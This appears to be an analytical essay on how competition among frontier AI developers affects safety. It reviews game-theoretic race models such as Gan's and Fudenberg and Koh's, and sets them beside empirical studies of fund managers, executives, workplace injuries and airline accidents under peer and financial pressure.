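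In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a race between AI developers and breaks it down by cause. Each developer in the model divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months throughout this period.

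Danger comes both from having a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. In the baseline, a year of research cuts the hazard (the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened already) at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives knowledge more time to accumulate but also means more months of exposure at each level of capability.

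Each developer picks a constant share of computing power for capability research, while its safety share stays at 5%. Developers in this model therefore choose how fast to go, not how many safety researchers to employ. Holding back still counts as safety investment, though. A developer's payoff is

exp(−H) × exp(−r·T) × (B + Π·p)

H is the hazard accumulated across the industry, T is the developer's arrival date, and r is the monthly discount rate. B is what each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, Π is a commercial prize, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ). If κ is 0.075, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

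Let V be the accumulated hazard that one more month of delay would remove. With N developers, each bears 1/N of the hazard its own speed adds, so it weighs V/N against the gain from arriving a month sooner. That gain is r from discounting plus κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying by N gives the point at which a racing developer stops speeding up:

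V = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

A common rule that sets one research share for all developers instead stops at V = r, because it accounts for the whole hazard and someone wins the prize regardless of speed.

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the racing figure is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard borne by other developers, and 7.5 from the contest. A racing developer therefore requires about 33 times as much hazard reduction to wait another month as it would under the common rule. It puts half its computing power into capability research and finishes in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, it finishes in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

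To find how much of that gap the contest explains, Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality (each developer's disregard for the danger it imposes on others) one after the other. The share attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. The table gives results for two values of the full-speed probability, the chance of catastrophe when all developers put half their computing power into capability research.

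| | Full-speed probability 75% | Full-speed probability 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule (%) | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Contest's share of the gap, removing it first (%) | 91 | 69 |
| Contest's share of the gap, removing it second (%) | 39 | 20 |
| Average of the two orders (%) | 65 | 44 |

In the 75% case, removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, while removing only the externality lowers it to 33%. The contest alone therefore explains much more of the risk than the externality alone. The two causes multiply each other because a developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates in effect triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including the prize.

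Developers would neglect harm to others even if nobody ranked them, so the externality does not depend on comparison. On Gan's averages, competition for position explains most of the excess danger if AI is very dangerous and less than half if it is moderately dangerous.

The first of these results is partly circular. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put exactly half their computing power into research. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 of the required 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If a founder's ambition or pressure from investors drives real developers, that remainder would include its effect too. Gan acknowledges that the one-half target largely determines the contest's share of the 8.3 points.

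### Slower research, safer research and lone restraint

Because the safety share stays constant in the baseline, Gan also tests what happens when every developer must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. If developers still race, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%. If they coordinate with the same safety share, it is 4.1%. The racing developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. This response is probably exaggerated, since the payoff excludes customer revenue, which real companies need. The direction is still plausible, because a developer has less reason to go slowly if safety work makes speed less dangerous.

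Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted audits of their safety controls but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but it doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from getting ahead. The model doesn't include auditors, so it can't show how well the audits would work.

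One developer acting alone also achieves little. If it adopts the research share that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. UChicago Harris reports that in their model, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to small acts of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what every survivor keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals don't respond to small changes.

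Adding competitors raises the risk of catastrophe in the model. Two racing developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many developers there are. If each extra developer adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as the field grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

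### How far to trust the calibration

All of these figures describe a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% probability and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the size of the prize and the growth of computing power. The 69 months also depend on very patient owners, with a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, developers under the common rule put just 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, which is close to a halt. At 9%, the condition V = r gives 55 months and a 12% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, arrival would take 30 months under the best such rule, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

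The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes developers settle on a 50% research share. A shorter period spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each month of waiting adds more exposure. Even so, with κ held at its baseline value and a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months, developers race at the 95% limit.

The calibration also fails if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push developers past 50% without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5% to 10%. A probability that assumes full-speed development should be higher than a general estimate, so the surveys don't rule the model out. But they make the 75% case a poor basis for judging how much competition matters in general.

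### When firms can respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit is exp(α·A − β·A′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's, so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β.

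If the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the main comparison is simple. For each unit of current profit, two level firms that race forever can expect

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

and two firms that stay level with safety can expect

1 / (r − g(α − β))

When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more and lasting restraint is impossible. When λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Between these two limits, either racing or restraint can last.

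With α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and r at 3, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.400 if both restrain themselves and 0.345 if both race. Both firms would prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. The gap between the limits is (1 − g)β, so it shrinks as a rival's progress matters less to profit. The risk of getting stuck in a race that both firms dislike therefore comes from the part of profit that depends on relative position.

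Firms can also hide their progress. Suppose a new model becomes visible to rivals and can earn profits only after a lag. A firm that abandons restraint can then build a lead before its rival responds. In the same numerical example, restraint is worth 0.400 to a firm. Abandoning it is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 time units and 0.410 if the lag is 1, so restraint fails at the longer lag. The break-even lag is about 0.61, long enough to build a lead that raises the firm's profit 36% above what it would earn against a rival at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

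### What rivals know about each other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, danger increases when firms know about their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, firms find it harder to sustain restraint when capabilities are hidden. These results are compatible because the knowledge concerns different things in the two models, and only some of the firms can act on it in time.

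In Armstrong's model, teams start with different capabilities and each makes a single choice. By learning about their rivals, they find out how close the race is, and a close race tempts them to cut safety. They cannot reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one, because the race is over once everyone has chosen. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can start level and both know it, so there is no gap to discover. Over time, each learns whether the other has kept to a safe pace and can respond if it has not.

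Armstrong's result also depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption in a model of two states, so that a state with a lower score can win by luck. When capabilities are public, the states take fewer risks if the gap between them is wide and more if it is narrow. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decides the outcome. A small lead in AI development may not be that decisive if customers can easily switch to a model released slightly later.

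Faster information doesn't always help, even when firms can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that advance until they stop for good and learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster is certain. But if each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, a somewhat shorter delay can also destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each would rather wait the shorter time for confirmation that the other has stopped. When the delay is shorter still, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

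In Gan's model, if all developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. They would then slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, so publication would achieve less than it does in the model.

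For AI developers, these distinctions separate two practices that are both regarded as transparency. One is publishing test scores for released models, which shows how close the race is and can intensify it. The other is promptly sharing information about work inside the company, which restraint depends on. A developer can publish many test scores without sharing that information.

### A prize without an audience

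Developers in these models respond to a prize, profits and the risk of disaster. None of the models includes investors who revalue a company each day, employees who might leave for a rival, or managers with a reputation to protect. The models can therefore show why a developer might sacrifice safety to get ahead, but not whether being judged against rivals adds to the pressure to do so.

These models also reveal little about convergence, for a related reason. Gan's main results compare cases in which all developers choose the same research share, so they can't show whether the fear of standing out narrows differences between developers. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, a developer benefits from safety only when it prevents a disaster. No one rewards a developer for being visibly safer than its rivals, so the models' assumptions rule out competition to be safer.

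A prize and an audience can also exist separately. A developer might race for a dominant market position even if nobody published a ranking. A fund manager whose returns trail other funds' may lose clients every year, although the competition has no end point and no prize for coming first.

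## Records of fund managers and executives judged against peers

Finance offers the fullest record of how people behave when others rank them. A mutual fund pools savers' money, invests it and publishes its returns, so anyone can rank its manager against others with the same aim. Researchers can also see what each manager bought and whether they kept their job. These data can show whether people under comparison copy their peers, take bigger risks when they fall behind, or neglect work whose benefits come late, though none of the data cover safety investment.

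### The cost of standing out

Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), followed 453 managers of American stock funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted managers as dismissed if they lost a fund and then left the business or moved to a smaller fund. By this definition, 15.5% of managers were dismissed in an average year.

Among managers under 45 who trailed the market, each additional percentage point of shortfall raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.7 percentage points. Among those who beat the market, each additional point of outperformance lowered it by only 0.3 points. Young managers therefore have good reason to stay close to the market average, since a bad year hurts their job security much more than a good year helps it.

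Chevalier and Ellison then compared managers with similar results but different portfolios. A 35-year-old whose mix of industries was unusual (one standard deviation further than average from the mix at similar funds) was 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose their job after trailing the market, and 2 points more likely even after beating it, though the second estimate is much less certain. For a 45-year-old, the added risk after beating the market almost disappears. Younger managers held more conventional portfolios and took fewer risks of their own.

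The main weakness is that a fund company may punish unusual choices for reasons unrelated to a manager's reputation. Savers who buy a growth fund expect growth stocks. In 1995 Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, bet heavily on technology and beat 80% of growth funds. He later moved into cash and bonds, and he left in 1996 after the press criticised both choices. Fidelity's customers could reasonably have complained that the fund was no longer what they had bought.

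Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, face a similar penalty. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) compared experienced and inexperienced analysts. The inexperienced ones were more likely to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was equal, and they stayed closer to the consensus. But employers know things about their analysts that accuracy measures miss, so some of the apparent penalty for boldness may be a penalty for careless work.

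Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to move to better jobs. During a stock market mania, optimism helped careers more and accuracy helped less. Brokerages make money when people buy shares, so optimistic analysts helped their employers. By analogy, investors in a boom might forgive an AI developer that promises more than its rivals more readily than one that tests longer.

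Analysts as a group may not herd. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that the average analyst gives private information too much weight, which is the opposite of herding. This is compatible with the evidence on inexperienced analysts, because Hong and colleagues compared junior analysts with senior ones, whereas Chen and Jiang compared all analysts with the most accurate use of the available information. Career risk can make junior analysts rely less on private information than senior ones do, even if both still give it too much weight.

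### Copying or reacting to the same news

If four AI developers all expand their security teams in the same spring, they may have copied each other, or they may all have read about the same break-in. A little algebra shows why the figures alone can't settle it. Let each company's change be

y = s + β·m

where s is the push from the shared news, m is the average change among all the companies, and β is the strength of imitation. Averaging over the companies gives

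m = s / (1 − β)

A push of 10 with no imitation and a push of 5 with β at 0.5 both move every company by 10, so the movements alone don't show how much the companies imitate each other. Economists call this the reflection problem. A researcher can avoid it by finding an event that pushes one company but not its peers.

Leary and Roberts (2014), in *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, used share prices to look for events that affected one company but not its competitors. They took the part of each company's return that market and industry movements don't explain. A company whose shares jump for reasons specific to it tends to issue shares and rely less on debt. If its competitors then also rely less on debt, even though nothing has happened to them, shared news is an unlikely explanation.

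Their data cover 9,126 American companies from 1965 to 2008. When peers' debt ratios rose by one standard deviation, a company's own ratio rose by 10%, a larger effect than any other factor they examined. As a check, they used unexpected share price changes at peers' customers in other industries and again found that companies imitated their peers. Such changes at randomly chosen companies in those industries had no effect.

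Imitation added about 8% to the effect of an outside change on debt in industries with many companies, and more than 70% in industries with few. Smaller and less profitable companies imitated the leaders, but the leaders did not imitate them. This fits the theories of reputation, but it also fits companies simply learning from successful ones.

Research and development spending didn't respond to share price surprises at peers. This complicates applying the study to AI safety, because safety investment seems more like research than debt. However, a jump in a company's share price affects its financing more directly than its research, so the test may have had little power to detect companies copying their peers' research spending. Later studies of innovation that used related methods did find that companies raise research spending when their peers do.

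Analysts who compare companies can also spread copying among them. Gomes, Gopalan and colleagues (2016), in *Analyst Coverage Network and Corporate Financial Policies*, found that when an outside cause changes one company's financing, other companies covered by the same analyst make similar changes. They used the peers of a company's peers to separate this effect from shared circumstances.

Fear of dismissal is a less certain explanation for copying by whole companies. Firms copy their peers' debt mostly where corporate governance is weak, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Governance Affects Mimicking Peers’ Financial Decisions* (2018). If managers copied mainly to protect their jobs, copying should be more common under strict boards. Companies that imitated successful but heavily indebted peers also ran a greater risk of default and paid more to borrow.

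### Classmates chosen at random

Random assignment also addresses the problem that people choose their peers. Two chief executives who are friends may make similar acquisitions because both always liked big deals, and that shared taste may be why they became friends. People assigned to groups at random cannot have picked each other for their tastes.

Harvard Business School has assigned its students to sections of about 90 in this way since the class of 1949, after balancing the sections for background. Section members take all their first-year courses together. In *Executive Networks and Firm Policies*, Shue (2012) traced 1,051 graduates who became top executives at large American companies between 1992 and 2009 to test whether executives from the same section made more similar decisions than those from different sections of the same class. Anything that affected the whole class, such as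 a recession at graduation, affected both groups equally.

Pay and acquisitions varied about 10% less within sections than across the class. Shue estimated that executives responded to a change in their whole section's circumstances at least 10% to 20% as strongly as to the same change in their own. She also found smaller peer effects on investment, debt and cash.

A persuasive professor could still have made the members of one section alike for life. Shue tested this using the reunions that each class holds every five years. Similarity in pay and acquisitions was more than twice as strong in the year after a reunion as in other years, a pattern that a professor's influence decades earlier would not produce.

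She also examined the effect of luck on pay. When an executive's industry did well, pay rose more for classmates from the same section than for other classmates, even if they worked in distant industries and after she controlled for the performance of their own companies. Good advice from the executive can't easily explain this, because the executive's extra pay came from the industry's fortunes. The classmates may have wanted to keep up with the executive, or higher pay elsewhere may have meant better outside offers for them.

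An anecdote about the class of 1949 suggests how such comparison feels. Two close friends of Tom Murphy, of the broadcaster Cap Cities/ABC, congratulated him on having made more money than anyone else in the class. Then one of them mentioned that the head of Xerox must be worth four times as much. The person telling the story recalled that Murphy looked as if his heart had stopped.

The study's main limitation is that classmates are primarily friends and only occasionally competitors. The typical chief executive or finance chief in the data also had only two section peers who were in the data, so the estimates depend on many small comparisons. Still, the study is the best evidence in this literature that acquaintance causes changes in decisions at large companies.

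### Gambling from behind

Savers put most of their new money into the funds at the top of the annual rankings. A fund that finishes eightieth out of a hundred therefore loses little more than one that finishes sixtieth, while a fund that finishes first gains a great deal. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, predicted that managers who were behind at midyear would take more risk for the rest of the year.

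In "Of Tournaments and Temptations", Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks examined 334 American growth funds and treated each year as a separate contest. In strategy+business, they explained the temptation to gamble with two invented managers. The trailing manager gains if a gamble works and is paid no less than she already expected if it fails, unless the loss is bad enough to cost her the job. The leading manager may reduce risk to protect the lead. In the data, volatility rose more for funds that were behind at mid-year than for those that were ahead.

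Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns for 230 funds, and the pattern disappeared. Brown and his co-authors had used monthly returns, which leave only five observations for estimating a fund's volatility over the rest of the year if the year is split at the end of July. If returns are independent and normally distributed, that estimate has a standard error of about 35%, compared with 7% for an estimate from the roughly 105 daily returns in the same months. Busse attributed the earlier finding to correlation between one day's returns and the next, which biases volatility estimates based on monthly returns.

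Neither result has settled the debate. Later researchers found that trailing funds took more risk in some periods and leading funds did in others. Theorists have also shown that leaders may rationally choose the riskier portfolio. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) still starts from the 1996 argument, although the first evidence for it has held up less well.

A fund company profits from a spectacular year, which encourages risk-taking, but a young manager who has a terrible year may be fired, which discourages it. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on which peers the manager is compared with. *Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno, 2014) examined 3,225 American funds from 1980 to 2006. Managers who fell behind other funds in their own company took more risk, while those who fell behind funds at other companies made changes that didn't necessarily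 add risk. The paper suggests that managers see a shortfall against colleagues as a personal threat and a shortfall against outside rivals as the company's problem. The researchers inferred these motives from returns and portfolios, without asking the managers.

Analysts who are behind their peers become bolder. Yin and Zhang found this in data from 1991 to 2007 in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, and the effect was stronger for inexperienced analysts and near the end of the contest. Hong, Kubik and Solomon, however, found that inexperienced analysts were timid. Zwiebel's theory reconciles the two findings, since a person who already expects to be dismissed has little to lose by standing out.

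### Pay tied to rivals' results

Many companies' executive contracts tie pay to performance relative to peers. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set* (Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans, 2021) reports that the share of chief executives with such terms rose from 20% in 2006 to 55% in 2018. The possible rewards are up to 75% of the previous year's total pay, or roughly $7 million for an average chief executive, according to an article in Strategic Finance.

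The typical contract resembles a tournament only in that it pays by rank. De Angelis and Grinstein (2016), in *Relative Performance Evaluation in CEO Compensation*, examined the 2007 pay disclosures of 494 large American companies. Of the contracts that compared the company with peers, 88% paid by rank, usually over three years. But when one company ranked itself against another, the other usually didn't reciprocate, so each chief executive was compared with a different group.

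Companies that name each other as benchmarks for executive pay seem to compete harder. The *Strategic Finance* article counted newspaper headlines about price cuts, new products, lawsuits and other competitive moves by the largest American companies from 2006 to 2017. The average company made about 33 such moves a year. Among companies with peer-based pay, those with the most overlap between peer groups made 36% more moves than those with none. They also spent more on advertising and had lower profit margins. The contracts may not be the cause, since companies that choose each other as benchmarks may already be fiercer rivals.

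Illegal cartels provide a better test. A chief executive whose pay depends on beating a rival can gain by cutting prices so far that both companies lose money, if the rival loses more. Economists call this sabotage. Cartel members have agreed not to compete on price, so their boards can use peer-based pay with less danger. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, found that cartel members were about 60% more likely than other companies to use peer-based pay, and more than twice as likely in concentrated industries.

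Companies were about five times as likely to drop peer-based pay terms in the year the authorities broke up their cartel as in an ordinary year. Peer-based pay was also associated with higher sales volumes and more advertising outside cartels but not inside them. These results suggest that boards regard sabotage as a real risk, though the evidence on broken cartels is limited because they make up only 0.5% of the sample.

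A few companies dominate frontier AI, and boards in such concentrated markets tend to avoid tying executives' pay to performance against peers. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021) wrote an algorithm that builds a suitable peer group for any company. They found that companies that had good peers available but didn't use them to set pay were typically in concentrated industries.

In the 2007 disclosures that De Angelis and Grinstein read, companies that compared their executives with peers tied an average of 49% of the value of performance-based awards to the comparison. But *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025), which analyzed more than 350,000 American executive contracts from 2006 to 2021, found that only 10% of performance goals were relative. About 90% were absolute, such as a target for earnings per share. Of the companies with relative goals in 2021, roughly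 40% compared themselves solely with a broad index such as the S&P 500, which contains too many companies for a chief executive to sabotage.

Bongioanni and colleagues then simulated competition between companies with and without the relative goals. The goals raised output by about 0.09% and lowered markups by about 0.06%. Even in simulations that put much more weight on relative goals, the gain in total welfare only doubled, to about 0.1%. The simulation covers prices and quantities but leaves out product quality and research, so it can't rule out an effect on work such as safety testing. Still, the small effects make formal pay contracts an unlikely source of strong pressure on AI developers. If comparison with peers affects them, it probably does so through share prices, recruitment and pride.

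### Cutting what pays off late

Stein's theory predicts that managers will cut good long-term work that investors can't see. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would reduce spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value. The question was hypothetical and the loss it described was small, so the survey is better evidence of executives' willingness to make such choices than of the damage those choices cause.

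In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen tested whether concern about the short-term share price leads chief executives to invest less. Executives receive shares that they can't sell until a set date, when the shares vest. A chief executive with many shares vesting this quarter cares more about this quarter's price. Boards usually set vesting dates years ahead, so current business prospects are unlikely to determine them. In quarters when more shares vested, growth in research and capital spending slowed, and companies issued more favorable earnings guidance. The study doesn't show how much of the lost spending was worthwhile, because a manager under pressure may also cut waste.

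Evidence on stock market listing is more divided. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less and reacted less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices respond strongly to earnings news. But the study mainly measured investment in fixed assets, and companies that stay private may differ from listed ones in ways that matching on size and industry can't remove.

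The newer *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) found the reverse using American corporate tax returns, which cover private companies far better than commercial databases do. Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research, and companies shifted their investment towards research after going public. The benefit of access to capital apparently outweighed any effect of shareholder impatience.

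Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) suggests that a company's research total can hide a change in the kind of research it does. Companies that go public differ from those that withdraw, so Bernstein estimated the effect of going public from movements in the Nasdaq index just after each company filed to list. A fall in the index leads some companies to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with their own research. Among companies that went public, the quality of in-house patents, measured by later citations, fell by roughly 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies compensated by hiring new inventors and buying outside technology. Patents capture only part of research and would capture very little work on AI safety.

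Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism is a serious problem. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he pointed out that critics had been making the charge since at least the early 1980s. If companies had underinvested for that long, he argued, their profits should have suffered by then, but profits were near record highs. He added that investors paid high prices for young companies with no profits. Investors in AI developers have likewise funded years of large losses in the hope of later gains.

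Kaplan's argument is strong against the claim that companies neglect investment that would eventually pay their shareholders, but much weaker against the claim that AI developers neglect safety. A developer's profits might never fall if it cut safety work that mainly benefits the public, so decades of high profits would be consistent with persistent neglect.

Newcomers have a further reason to prefer quick results. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* presents a model, supported by data on American mutual funds, in which new managers choose short-term investments because these reveal their skill sooner. If the investments fail, the managers leave the business. Managers with a proven record can wait longer for results. A young AI company that must prove itself before its next funding round is in a similar position to a new manager, but its failures may affect people other than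 its investors.

### From hired managers to founders

Findings that depend on the risk of dismissal apply least well to AI developers. Chevalier and Ellison's young managers worked in a business where about one in six managers lost their jobs each year, and a founder with voting control faces no comparable risk. Contracts that tie pay to peers' performance are also less relevant, because De Angelis and Grinstein found that companies use them less when the chief executive is the founder. They suggest that founders' skills are worth most at their own company, so boards have less reason to worry about rivals hiring them away.

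Research directors and product heads at AI companies, however, are hired managers who can lose their jobs, and their colleagues lead comparable teams. The fund data suggest that managers take more risk when they fall behind colleagues, so a founder who ignores rankings may still employ people who respond to them. The evidence on such gambling is too contested to support a firmer prediction.

The findings on copying among companies should apply better to AI developers, because copying was strongest in small groups and ran from leaders to followers. If one or two leading developers set a visible standard for safety, Leary and Roberts' results suggest that weaker ones would move towards it, whether it was high or low. But companies can copy only what they can see, and safety budgets, unlike debt ratios, generally don't appear in published accounts. Developers may therefore adopt similar testing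 schedules and published policies while still spending very different amounts on safety. As more developers list their shares, the same analysts will cover several of them, which adds the channel for copying that Gomes and colleagues identified.

The peer influence Shue found doesn't depend on a board or a stock market. The executives she studied influenced each other through friendship and personal standing, so a founder who can't be dismissed may still care a good deal about what other founders achieve. The effect was moderate even among people who had spent a year in the same classroom, and it was largest for pay and acquisitions, so its likely size for safety spending is unknown.

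Edmans, Fang and Lewellen's result on vesting shares has little bearing on a founder who doesn't plan to sell. Bernstein's finding about inventors may matter more, because safety researchers who become rich when a developer goes public can afford to leave. The developer could then lose much of its safety work without anyone deciding to cut it.

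## Safety under financial pressure in other industries

The closest evidence on how pressure to show results affects safety comes from factories, warehouses and airlines. US law requires them to report injuries or accidents, so researchers can compare those reports with each company's finances. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) notes that companies don't generally track what they spend on workplace safety, so researchers have to infer spending cuts from the reported injuries and accidents.

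### Just meeting the forecast

A listed company's shares can fall sharply when its quarterly earnings are even slightly below analysts' forecasts. eBay's fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether companies avoid such falls at the expense of worker safety. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they used injury records from 868 companies and excluded companies whose regulators already oversee worker safety.

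About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports these figures and puts the difference at 5% to 15% after controlling for other factors. Companies that missed their forecasts did not have the most injuries, as would be expected if struggling companies were simply more dangerous.

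At companies that narrowly met or beat earnings forecasts, injuries rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and with higher output per worker. But a late rush of orders could also explain the injuries, because it could lift earnings just past the forecast and tire workers without any manager choosing to sacrifice safety.

How much injuries cost the company also mattered. Caskey and Ozel's summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), reports a weaker link in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs by more, in heavily unionized industries, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

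Analysts may protect workers as well as endanger them. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety on earnings calls when analysts take part. The two effects are compatible, because managers can be tempted to put workers at risk when earnings are close to a forecast, even if analysts' scrutiny makes the company safer on average.

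### Shortage of money

Cohn and Wardlaw studied debt and cash instead of forecasts, using data on 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percentage points, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries didn't predict later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

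Companies choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Rising oil prices gave oil producers more cash for their other businesses. Injuries fell after the windfalls and rose after the credit freeze. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8% to 12%.

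The tests vary in strength. Injury rates at the affected and comparison workplaces were already diverging before the credit freeze, and the oil test depends on only 19 companies. The case for a causal effect rests mainly on similar results from three unrelated events. An earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that a company short of money may cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

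Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened when companies breached the terms of their loans and lenders pushed them to cut costs.

Yet plenty of money doesn't guarantee safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased when world metal prices rose. Time spent on safety costs more when each hour of production earns more. Shocks that raised only a mine's cash flow lowered injuries. The result on metal prices is probably a better guide to well-funded AI developers than the evidence on debt, because even a developer with ample cash loses more from a two-month delay when demand is booming.

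### Leaving the stock market

If stock market pressure makes companies less safe, safety should improve when they leave the market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, comparing each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison workplaces. The decline began in the second year after the buyout. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so a change in reporting is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

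After buyouts, injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders had traded often. In their 2018 draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw reported no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, and linked the improvement at public companies to relief from short-term market pressure. In the 2020 version, they call that conclusion speculative. Companies that attract many analysts differ from others in many ways. Executives also said in interviews that the new owners monitored operations more closely, which could have reduced injuries even if market pressure had never increased them.

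### Airline profits and accidents

Airline accidents resemble serious AI accidents more closely than workplace injuries do, because they are rare and can kill many people at once. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modeled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as

D × exp(β·M + other factors)

D is the number of departures and M is the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a fraction of revenue). The other factors include flight length and the airline's experience. Her main estimate of β was −0.97, which implies that raising the margin by 7.6 percentage points cuts the accident rate by about 7%, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

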